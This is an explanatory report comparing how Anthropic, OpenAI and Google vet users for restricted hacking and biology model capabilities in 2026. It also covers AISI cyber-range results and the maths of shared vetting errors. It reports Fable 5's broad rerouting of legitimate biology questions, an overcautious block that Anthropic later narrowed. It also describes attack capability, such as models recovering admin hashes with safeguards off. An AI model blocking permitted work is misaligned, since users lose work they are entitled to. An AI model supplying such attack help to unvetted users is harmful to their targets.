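# Inconsistent vetting standards across competing AI developers

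## Why AI developers vet users, and why their differences matter

AI developers are companies that train AI models and set the terms on which other people may use them. During 2026 the leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, began to limit some of their strongest models' capabilities, mostly in hacking and parts of biology, to customers they have checked. An ordinary user who asks for a working attack on a piece of software triggers safeguards: the model refuses, an automated filter blocks the answer, or monitoring flags the account. A user who has shown the developer who they are, what work they do and how they secure their accounts may get the answer. This check is called vetting, a capability held back in this way is a restricted capability, and a scheme that gives vetted users access to it, usually in tiers, is a trusted access program.

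Each developer sets its own rules for vetting users, so a security firm can pass at one company and fail at another with the same documents.

### One request, two purposes

AI developers vet users because they can rarely tell a request's purpose from the request itself. Suppose a hospital's security engineer learns that the software on a file server may have a flaw. She asks a model for an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get in, and runs it against a test copy of the server. If it works, she knows the flaw is real and can justify taking the server offline that night. After the repair, she runs it again to check that the fix holds. A criminal who wants to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom needs the same program and can ask for it in the same words. Work whose methods serve both protection and attack is called dual-use.

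Even mundane requests have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the first step of a repair or of a break-in. Only the engineer has authority over the server, but a filter that processes only the text cannot verify that, and a criminal can type "I am authorized to test this system" as easily as she can.

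A developer that knows nothing about its users has to treat a criminal and an engineer alike when they make the same request. Answering both helps the criminal, but refusing both denies the engineer a useful tool. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders had been meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Vetting solves this problem to the extent that the developer can learn from documents and track records what the request leaves out.

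### What to block, whom to exempt, when to withdraw

"Access" covers three separate decisions, and two developers can agree on one of them while they differ on the others.

A developer first decides which uses to block. Most are blocked only by default, and approval can lift the block, but a smaller set stays blocked for everyone. Under the current terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an approved user can validate exploits or, in a higher tier, run authorized break-in tests that the safeguards would otherwise stop. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or any request with stated malicious intent. Approval for security work also doesn't loosen Anthropic's safeguards in biology.

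The developer then decides which people or organizations to exempt from the default, mostly on the basis of documents. OpenAI lists identity and trust verification, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem as factors. The developer can accept a malicious applicant (a false acceptance) or reject a legitimate one (a false rejection). Given the same evidence, tightening the rules to reduce false acceptances will usually increase false rejections.

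The decision to withdraw access is based on what the user did after approval. Anthropic generally requires members of its program to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" where it sees activity that violates its policies. A user who loses access this way appeared trustworthy when they were approved, which makes the record of the ban informative to other developers and a mistaken ban harmful to the user.

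### How vetted access became normal in 2026

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. It had judged GPT-5.3-Codex its most capable model yet for security work. The pilot combined identity checks with an invitation-only route for teams that needed more permissive models. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in usage credits for defenders.

Anthropic went further on April 7. It withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to a group of large technology, security and financial companies, among them Apple, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it did so because the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major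 operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually strong security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the project a departure from how companies had previously released their proprietary frontier models.

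OpenAI soon took a similar approach, adding tiers to its own program and offering users in the highest ones GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for security work. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy the two companies were converging on. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and the company had just widened access to more than 200 companies and governments. That month it also released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, but sent some high-risk questions about hacking and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security work would go to the weaker model too.

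Vetted access began as a pilot, but within eight months standing programs had made it the ordinary way to get the strongest hacking models. In August OpenAI said it was delaying its next model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Days later it split its program for defenders, by then named Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends the lower tier, Blue, as the starting point for most defenders and reserves specialized security models for the upper tier, Red. The same month, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the company was expanding its verification program, which had until then covered only less capable model families. On October 6 Anthropic reorganized that program into three tiers and moved the Glasswing members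 into the top one.

### How dangerous the capabilities are

Checking users would be a nuisance with no benefit if the restricted capabilities were harmless. Two careful tests, one in hacking and one in biology, point to rather different conclusions about whether they are.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the first on December 1, 2026. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defense agency, reviewed the design. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network has three separate Windows account systems, one each for the company's corporate, management and research sides. Its defenses include a dedicated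 workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection software. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it has no deliberately weak path for a model to find.

Each run started on an attacker's machine that could reach the network but had no account on it. The model was told only to recover the password hash (the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password) of the research domain's chief administrator, and was given no hints. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Eight months earlier, Mythos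 Preview had been the first model to finish an easier AISI network, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

This does not prove that the models can break into any company. A misconfigured router let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they didn't have to compromise the outward-facing machines first. Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, responded during those 15 hours. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organizations rely on cloud services. On the other hand, Zorz also reports that AISI thinks better tooling, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

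AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe what a member of the public can do with them. The test is a fairly direct measure of the capability that safeguards withhold from the public, but it probably overstates what vetted users get, because OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place even for them. A run costs $168, which will deter hardly anyone, so keeping this capability from criminals depends on the safeguards and the decision about whom to exempt from them. AISI has so far run Zero Energy only on OpenAI's models, so it is unclear how much capability other developers have to guard. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nonetheless treats the progress of such models as a change in the risk calculation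 for every organization.

The biology evidence is weaker and older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 people also had the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests. Everyone worked on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organizers supplied goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group produced them.

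The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

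The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had little power to detect an effect. They calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, as a real attacker would. The trial tested novices using models that are now more than a year old, so Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

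The two results probably differ partly because of who did the work. In Zero Energy the model did everything itself on a computer, while in the laboratory a beginner had to carry out the advice with steady hands and sterile technique. For now, the case for restricting hacking is better supported than the case for restricting biology, which rests more on how severe a disaster could be and on what newer models might do for people with more training.

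### The two justifications for private gatekeeping

The first reason developers give for vetting is safety: it keeps restricted capabilities from malicious users while letting defenders benefit from them. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) starts from the premise that these capabilities should reach defenders broadly, with access that scales with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Developers mostly argue that vetting gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers get comparable tools, which is a weaker claim than that vetting is a lasting barrier. When it announced Glasswing, Anthropic expected that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to actors who would not deploy them safely, and OpenAI's case for Daybreak likewise refers to a narrowing window. A head start can still help if some malicious users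 get access, but it does little good if the defenders who need it are kept waiting or refused.

The other justification is fairness. Developers have to turn some applicants away, and a refusal is defensible if they apply relevant criteria equally to everyone. An applicant's permission to test the systems in question is plainly relevant, and so is the security of the account, since a thief could use a stolen one. Wealth and connections are not relevant, and OpenAI states that a purchase or contract cannot guarantee access. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant can strengthen the wider ecosystem, but the relevance of that criterion is less clear. It makes sense as a way to ration a scarce tool, but it favors large, well-known defenders over an honest consultant with three clients who is no more dangerous.

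The applicant's stake in vetting is partly commercial. Axios described the two companies as a new center of power in cybersecurity, because access to models had become a source of competitive advantage, alongside talent and data. It also pointed out that selective access lets the companies earn money from capabilities they consider too dangerous for general sale. That financial interest is a reason to look closely at how they choose customers, even if selective access is the right policy.

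The safety and fairness rationales for vetting are most convincing when all applicants go through a single process with one set of rules. In practice, an applicant whom one developer refuses can try another, and may not need to apply at all if an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run unsupervised, is good enough for the job. An honest applicant can face different criteria at each company, with no common standard to appeal to. Does either rationale still hold when each developer decides alone?

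## How the developers' access rules differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all vet applicants for access to restricted hacking capabilities and publish at least part of their rules. Anthropic publishes lists of the credentials it accepts. OpenAI publishes detailed account-security requirements but not its suitability checks. Google first considers how much society depends on the applicant.

These rules don't show how xAI, Meta, Mistral or the Chinese developers would treat the same people. An applicant can't avoid vetting by buying through a cloud company. Customers who use Claude through Microsoft Foundry still apply to Anthropic, and those who use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval.

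### Anthropic: published credentials

The current rules of the Cyber Verification Program are dated October 6, 2026, though Anthropic has since added newer models to them. Defense Access, the lowest of the three tiers, covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds authorized penetration tests (staged break-ins that a system's owner has agreed to) and the development of exploits and other attack tools. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, interbank transfers and flight operations. To qualify for it, a company must show that it is allowed to test such systems and that Red Team Access still blocks work it needs to do, so running a power grid is not enough.

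Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access. They need a paid plan, a physical government photo ID and a phone, since Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organizations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. Both kinds of applicant describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

Credentials matter most for Red Team Access, which only organizations can get. A penetration-testing firm needs one of the following in its own name:

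- authority to assign CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for software flaws
- full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association
- a recent credit for finding a flaw with a CVE number
- a testing accreditation, such as the one from the industry body CREST

A smaller firm with none of these can still apply if it has a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. In-house teams must prove that they are competent and that their company runs a serious security program, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Anthropic warns that meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee approval. It prefers evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile or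 a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Red Team Access covers up to 75 people per organization, and Specialized Access covers up to 25. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts toward the limit, and an organization that exceeds it loses that access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

Account security requirements also rise with the tier. For now, Defense Access requires organizations to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and to replace API keys, the codes that let software call the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, the second proof must resist phishing, and long-lived keys will no longer work. The higher tiers already require phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. Organizations attest to these controls, so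 some of the protection depends on their honesty.

Anthropic's approval covers only an organization's work on its own systems, plus independent bug hunting within the rules of a bounty program. A firm that wants to work for clients needs a second approval for each service it offers. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work they have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

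Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks but is currently missing that target because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target, since Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Applicants who request a higher tier than they qualify for get the lower tier while the review continues. Anyone refused can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic recommends doing so when something has changed or the evidence has improved.

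### OpenAI: hardware keys and private checks

OpenAI last updated its overview of Daybreak around November 19, 2026. Daybreak Blue makes several general-purpose models refuse less often when a user does defensive work. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and exploit development. Access to the newest of its specialized models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Red.

Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few hold Red access as exceptions. Individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and emailed login codes. They also need at least one physical security key that meets the FIDO2 standard. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. In August OpenAI set a September 1 deadline for adopting such keys, but it later gave existing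 users until October 1.

OpenAI's troubleshooting article, updated around November 14, gives more detail about security keys than about how applicants are vetted. It names two models of security key that don't qualify, and OpenAI can withdraw approval from a user who no longer has a working key. If an applicant fails verification and remains ineligible, Support "cannot override the decision" or give details of the checks behind it. The applicant can try again if the verification flow offers another attempt. Daybreak isn't available in every region, so some applicants can't start the process.

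OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a separate route for organizations. The applicant fills in a form, and Persona, an identity-verification service, emails the applicant's contact to verify the business. OpenAI then runs its own "eligibility and suitability checks". The guide has no equivalent of Anthropic's lists of credentials, so a firm cannot tell in advance whether a CREST accreditation or a one-year trading history will help. Red organizations must use single sign-on, which puts staff logins under central control. By default, software can call GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses.

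Client work is the least clear part of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI lets users test someone else's systems if they have explicit authorization, which a client's contract would seem to provide. It also lists penetration testing among the uses of Red. But the onboarding guide restricts Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". OpenAI has a separate Daybreak Partner Program for externally facing work. A consultancy could reasonably read these rules either way, so it would be wise to get an answer in writing before using Daybreak on a client's network.

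### Google: priority for critical organizations

Google launched its scheme on September 2. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) described a staged release to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology platforms that many other organizations depend on. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, reported more than 650 participating partners. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model specialized for finding and repairing flaws, and CodeMender, a software agent that runs the model and tests its repairs.

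An organization applies for access to Google's model through its Google Cloud account team, so it must first become a Cloud customer. According to Google DeepMind's undated page *Fairwind Program*, Google checks applicants' security history and their "record of ethical operations". Partners must use phishing-resistant login, track which employees use the model, and limit access to their internal security, incident-response or penetration-testing teams. Partners may use the model for authorized attack simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, but only for defensive or academic purposes. Google promises eligible applicants a response "as soon as we can".

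### The programs side by side

| | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI: Daybreak | Google DeepMind: Fairwind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of rules | October 6, 2026, with later additions | About November 14–19, 2026 | Undated; launched September 2, 2026 |
| Who may apply | Individuals for Defense; organizations for all tiers | Individuals for Blue; organizations for Blue and Red | Organizations, with priority for governments, critical infrastructure and core technology platforms |
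| Evidence | ID or business registration; credentials or track record for Red Team; authority to test critical systems for Specialized | ID for individuals; business verification and private suitability checks for organizations | Background check on security history and ethical record |
| Account security | Multi-factor login for Defense, phishing-resistant from December 15; device and network controls in higher tiers | Physical FIDO2 key for individuals; single sign-on for Red; address list for GPT-6 Cyber by default | Phishing-resistant login, access controls and tracking of staff use |
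| Seat limits | None by default for Defense organizations; 75 for Red Team; 25 for Specialized | No general cap given; access only for approved users or projects | No number given; internal security teams only |
| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service | Outside Daybreak; separate Partner Program | No sharing, redistribution or resale of access |
| Data retention | Required, with exemptions for some organizations | Depends on the customer's existing settings; no automatic zero retention | Not established |
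| Regions | No list in the program rules | Not available everywhere | Partners worldwide; exclusions not established |
| Government involvement | Joint review with the US government for Specialized | Applicants declare whether they are, or work for, a government body | Governments are priority users |
| Decision time | Two days for Defense; two weeks or more for Red Team; no target for Specialized | No fixed time | "As soon as we can" for eligible partners |
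| Reasons for refusal | Decision or request for more information by email | Support gives no details of the checks | Not established |
| Retry or appeal | New application after seven days | New attempt if the verification flow offers one; Support cannot override | Not established |

Anthropic's seven-day rule and OpenAI's retry option both send the applicant back to the company that refused her, so neither is an appeal in the usual sense. The seven-day rule is much more useful to someone who has since earned a certificate than to someone who thinks Anthropic misread the evidence the first time.

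The rules are also changing quickly. In August, OpenAI described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals, but individuals can no longer apply for Red. An early-October version of Anthropic's article gave a single target of seven business days for decisions, and Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for customer-facing products. An applicant who relies on a colleague's experience from the summer may prepare the wrong documents.

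### Three applicants

An independent bug hunter looks for flaws in companies' software and collects rewards through their bounty programs. She works alone, has a passport, and can describe several flaws she has reported.

Published rules settle most of her case. At Anthropic she can apply for Defense Access, which explicitly includes bug hunters, and her bounty work counts as internal use because she does it on her own account. She should hear back in about two days. Defense Access will help her confirm that a flaw is real, but it doesn't cover exploit development as such. She can't move up to Red Team Access, however good her record, because that tier excludes individuals. The line between validating a flaw and developing an exploit isn't always obvious, so she may still run into blocks on work she thinks her tier covers.

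At OpenAI, she buys a hardware key, verifies her identity and applies for Blue. This takes more preparation, and the outcome is less predictable because OpenAI runs undisclosed checks. If OpenAI approves her, the terms of each bounty program should authorize her to test the software. She has no obvious way to join Google's Fairwind, which admits organizations and limits use to their internal teams. As an ordinary Cloud customer, she could still use CodeMender with Google's public models, as Flynn notes.

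A two-person testing firm, registered eight months ago, wants to run penetration tests, so it needs more than the lowest access tier. Both partners left a large consultancy and hold recognized certifications, and the firm already has a satisfied client.

The firm's result at Anthropic may depend on whether it has a recent CVE credit in its own name. If it does, it meets the evidence requirement for testing firms, which doesn't mention age. Without that credit, or one of the alternatives, it falls under the rules for smaller firms and misses the one-year registration requirement by four months. Its certifications and client reference don't make up for this, because a smaller firm needs every item. A credit that one of the partners earned at the old employer probably won't help either, since the proof has to be in the firm's name. Reapplying after seven days wouldn't help unless the firm had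 found and reported a flaw in the meantime.

Anthropic could still give the firm Defense Access. To use it for clients, the partners would have to register a managed service and name a security contact and an officer who takes responsibility. That approval takes about a week, but it wouldn't extend Defense Access to full penetration tests.

OpenAI's guides give no minimum age for a company, so the firm could in principle get Red access in its first year, but its business model is an obstacle. OpenAI's onboarding guide excludes externally offered security services, which seems to cover exactly what the partners sell. They would have to limit their use of Daybreak to their own research and apply to the Partner Program for the services they sell. Established testing firms do find Daybreak useful on those terms. In August, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber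 had taken less than a day to finish vulnerability research that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort.

Google has almost complete discretion over the decision. Flynn mentions cybersecurity partners among the groups that Fairwind serves, but a new firm with two employees isn't a government, a utility or a core technology platform. It also has little security history for Google to check.

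A ten-year-old security firm with a CREST accreditation and 40 testers works mainly for police forces. They pay it to test their networks and sometimes to analyze the malware on seized computers.

The firm has the best credentials of the three applicants and is well under Anthropic's cap of 75, but its customers are a problem. In the early-October version of the rules, Anthropic said it takes "a more cautious approach" to organizations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because of the higher risk that someone will pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. It also considered whether someone could compel the organization to give access. The current version omits this passage, and the firm cannot tell whether Anthropic dropped the policy or only stopped describing it. A government's own red team has a published list of evidence to supply, so a police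 force's application could be easier to prepare than its contractor's.

The firm must declare on OpenAI's application form for organizations, *Request Daybreak Access*, whether its request directly supports work for a government entity. The form includes no explanation of how the answer affects the decision. Google ranks governments among its first priorities, so close ties to the police might help the firm there, though Google could also count some police work against the firm's ethical record. The same customer list could therefore help the firm at one company and hurt it at another, and the firm would find out which only by applying.

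The three applicants differ in how well they can prepare. The bug hunter can predict most of her result from the rules, and the new firm can at least find the requirement it fails. The police contractor has the best documents but the least predictable outcome, because all three companies rely on judgment to decide its case. These differences are not necessarily unfair, since some may reflect real differences in risk.

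### Stricter rules or stronger capabilities

One developer can look stricter than another only because it controls access to something more dangerous. First comparing what each approval allows helps identify real differences in strictness.

OpenAI's own figures show a very large gap between its access tiers. Its internal test used requests for advanced attack techniques, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. One request was for a tool that bypasses the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which comes with Red access, completed 95.0% of the requests. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue access is more useful than the 2.0% suggests, because the test consists of the sort of work that OpenAI reserves for Red. But Blue access gives users little of the capability that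 worries OpenAI most.

Most of that gap reflects which requests the models will answer rather than how skilled they are. On a hard test of turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits, although GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on an easier exploit test. Similarly, Anthropic's public Fable 5.2 and restricted Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Both companies are deciding whose requests an already capable model will answer.

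Anthropic's lowest tier, Defense Access, includes Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable security model, with safeguards set for that tier. OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on its newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, at its lowest tier, Blue, and relaxes them only for Red. The bug hunter therefore gets reduced refusals only on older or less capable models at OpenAI, even though she has to meet a tougher login requirement there. If the rules depended only on how dangerous the models are, she would expect the tougher requirement to come with reduced refusals on the more capable models. However, Anthropic hasn't published a completion rate for Defense Access to compare with OpenAI's 2.0%, and its remaining safeguards may block just as many of the advanced requests.

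Google restricts access the most of the three developers, and its model's power alone doesn't explain why. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, presented the predecessor of the current Fairwind model as a lightweight, cheaper alternative to large security models. With the same number of attempts at Chrome's JavaScript engine, it found 55 distinct confirmed problems, compared with 47 for the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash. That is a fairly modest advantage over a mainline model, but Popa and Flynn also report that it wrote a fully reliable exploit for a flaw in one of Google's own production services, defeating two standard memory protections. The model is clearly worth guarding, but Google also seems to be rationing an early advantage so that the most important defenders get it first.

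No common measurement shows how much capability each company has to guard. Anthropic lists scores of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for GPT-6 Cyber on CyScenarioBench, a security benchmark, but notes that each laboratory's score is based on different tasks, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

Differences in strictness are easiest to see in rules about the applicant rather than the model. A consultancy that runs a model on a customer's server creates much the same risk whichever company trained the model, yet Anthropic will consider the arrangement within its program and OpenAI sends it elsewhere. A physical security key protects an account from theft equally well at either company, but only OpenAI states explicitly that an individual must own one. Only Anthropic's published requirements include the one-year registration rule. Because these rules concern how to judge applicants,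 the companies could align them without agreeing on how dangerous their models are.

### Biology

In biology the developers rely more on the applicant's institution. They also block a wider range of ordinary professional work by default.

Claude Fable 5 also rerouted risky chemistry questions at launch, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Its biology filter was very broad at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on August 7, explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions so that it could release the model for everything else. Anthropic then rewrote the rules the filter learns from and retrained it, which cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Users should now get direct answers about lab results, symptoms and textbook biology.

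After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic considers such work dual-use. A company that makes a live vaccine, for example, has to grow the germ that the vaccine protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning help they couldn't find elsewhere. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues doesn't support a claim that strong, but it tested novices with models from mid-2025.

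Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 27, offers a cheaper team plan to verified principal investigators at academic and nonprofit institutions, and up to $50,000 in credits per project. Fable's biology blocks still applied to scientists on that plan while Anthropic worked with the US government on a way to provide access to its Mythos models.

Life scientists can now apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which provides Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Mythos by default, as it does for security users. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Fable 5.2, so an approved biologist gets an assistant that answers more of her questions but is no more knowledgeable. The difference will vary greatly by field. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a broad benchmark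 of scientific computing tasks, so the safeguards hardly interfered there, but a virologist could expect them to interfere far more often.

OpenAI divides biology access differently, with one program for its general models and another for specialized ones. The general program is for organizations, and *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Much of the agreement concerns threats from inside the organization. The customer must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk, and a named person who oversees use of the program. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorized access. OpenAI may suspend access without a refund "in its sole discretion".

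The specialized models belong to the GPT-Rosalind family. OpenAI announced the first one on April 16 in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) and limited access to qualified enterprise customers in the United States. These customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. On September 11, OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide.

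OpenAI now offers GPT-Rosalind in two tiers, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, updated around November 1. The lower tier, Discovery, is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. It uses an older model, but OpenAI monitors it more strictly than the higher tier, Research, which requires a further review and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI may monitor Research customers less strictly because it has already examined them more closely.

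Location and employer matter more here than in the hacking programs. The principal investigator of a laboratory at a US university without an enterprise agreement can apply through a dedicated academic plan. A similar laboratory in Canada would apparently have to apply as an organization with a business or enterprise agreement. Approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to its neighbors, even if they share a university email domain. An independent biologist without an institution has no published route to GPT-Rosalind, whereas an independent bug hunter can apply for Blue. OpenAI does accommodate some smaller applicants, and its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for trusted developers who build tools against biological threats.

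As in Daybreak, approved users of GPT-Rosalind may not pass the model on to customers. The handling of refusals is slightly more open. Applicants who don't understand the next step can contact Support about the decision, but OpenAI doesn't promise a reason, a second review, or approval of a new application.

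## Whether the least strict developer sets the level of protection

A malicious applicant needs only one approval from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and can keep trying until one of them gives it. The least strict developer alone sets the level of protection only if all the developers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, each developer's errors add to the total chance that the applicant is approved somewhere, so a strict developer still helps to reduce it.

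### One approval is enough

Let q be the share of malicious applicants a developer approves (its false acceptance rate) and r the share of legitimate applicants it refuses (its false rejection rate). The developers' published rules include neither number, so the figures that follow are illustrative.

Suppose three developers have a q of 2%, 5% and 10%. A malicious applicant fails completely only if all three catch the deception. If the errors are independent, so that one developer's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely, that happens 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 83.8% of the time. The chance of at least one approval is the remainder:

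1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q2)(1 − q3) = 16.2%

The total is well above the 10% who would get past the laxest developer alone. If the strictest developer halves its rate to 1%, the total falls to 15.4%. If the laxest halves its rate to 5%, the total falls to 11.6%. The difference is mostly because the laxest developer's rate drops by five percentage points and the strictest's by one. A cut of one percentage point lowers the total by about 0.93 points at the laxest developer and 0.86 at the strictest, so cuts of equal size help nearly as much at any developer. But the laxest developer can probably make them more cheaply, since it can copy checks that its rivals already run.

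The same arithmetic helps legitimate applicants. If r, the chance of refusing an honest applicant, is 20%, 30% and 40% at the three developers, the chance that all of them refuse her is r1 · r2 · r3, or 2.4%. But this assumes that she applies to all three. If she picks one at random and gives up after a refusal, her chance of not being approved is 30%. A criminal expecting a large ransom may well be more willing to keep applying than a consultant with a deadline.

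Other ways of deciding give very different results. The rows below use the same q and r as the example, except for the common decision, which assumes a single process with a q of 3% and an r of 25%.

| How the three developers decide | Malicious applicant gets access | Legitimate applicant gets none |
|---|---|---|
| Separately, unrelated errors | 16.2% | 2.4% |
| Separately, fully shared errors | 10% | 20% |
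| One common decision | 3% | 25% |
| Majority vote, unrelated errors | 0.8% | 21.2% |
| Any refusal binds all, unrelated errors | 0.01% | 66.4% |

A common decision lets in fewer malicious applicants than separate decisions do, but it excludes more legitimate ones. Imagine 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 are malicious. Separate decisions let in about 16 malicious applicants and leave about 240 legitimate ones without any access. The common decision lets in 3 malicious applicants and excludes about 2,475 legitimate ones. Whether it's worth excluding more than another 2,200 legitimate applicants to stop 13 malicious ones depends on what those 13 could do, and the answer may differ between a tool for breaking into websites and help with a pathogen.

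### When the same deception works everywhere

With fully shared errors, any deception that fools a strict developer also fools every laxer one. A malicious applicant then succeeds as often as the least strict developer wrongly approves one, which is 10% of the time. In this case the least strict developer does set the level of protection, and the strictest could halve its error rate without lowering that figure. Likewise, an honest applicant refused by the least strict developer is also refused by all the others, so 20% of honest applicants get no access.

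Shared errors help safety much less than they hurt honest applicants. Going from unrelated to fully shared errors cuts the success rate of malicious applicants by 6.2 percentage points but raises the share of honest applicants who are completely excluded by 17.6 points.

Real vetting must lie in between, because the developers check many of the same things. A convincing forged registration document could fool several of them. If they use language models to help read applications, choosing models from different suppliers may not make the readings independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) questions the widespread assumption that using several different models is better than using one, and simulates a labor market in which firms screen résumés with the same or different models.

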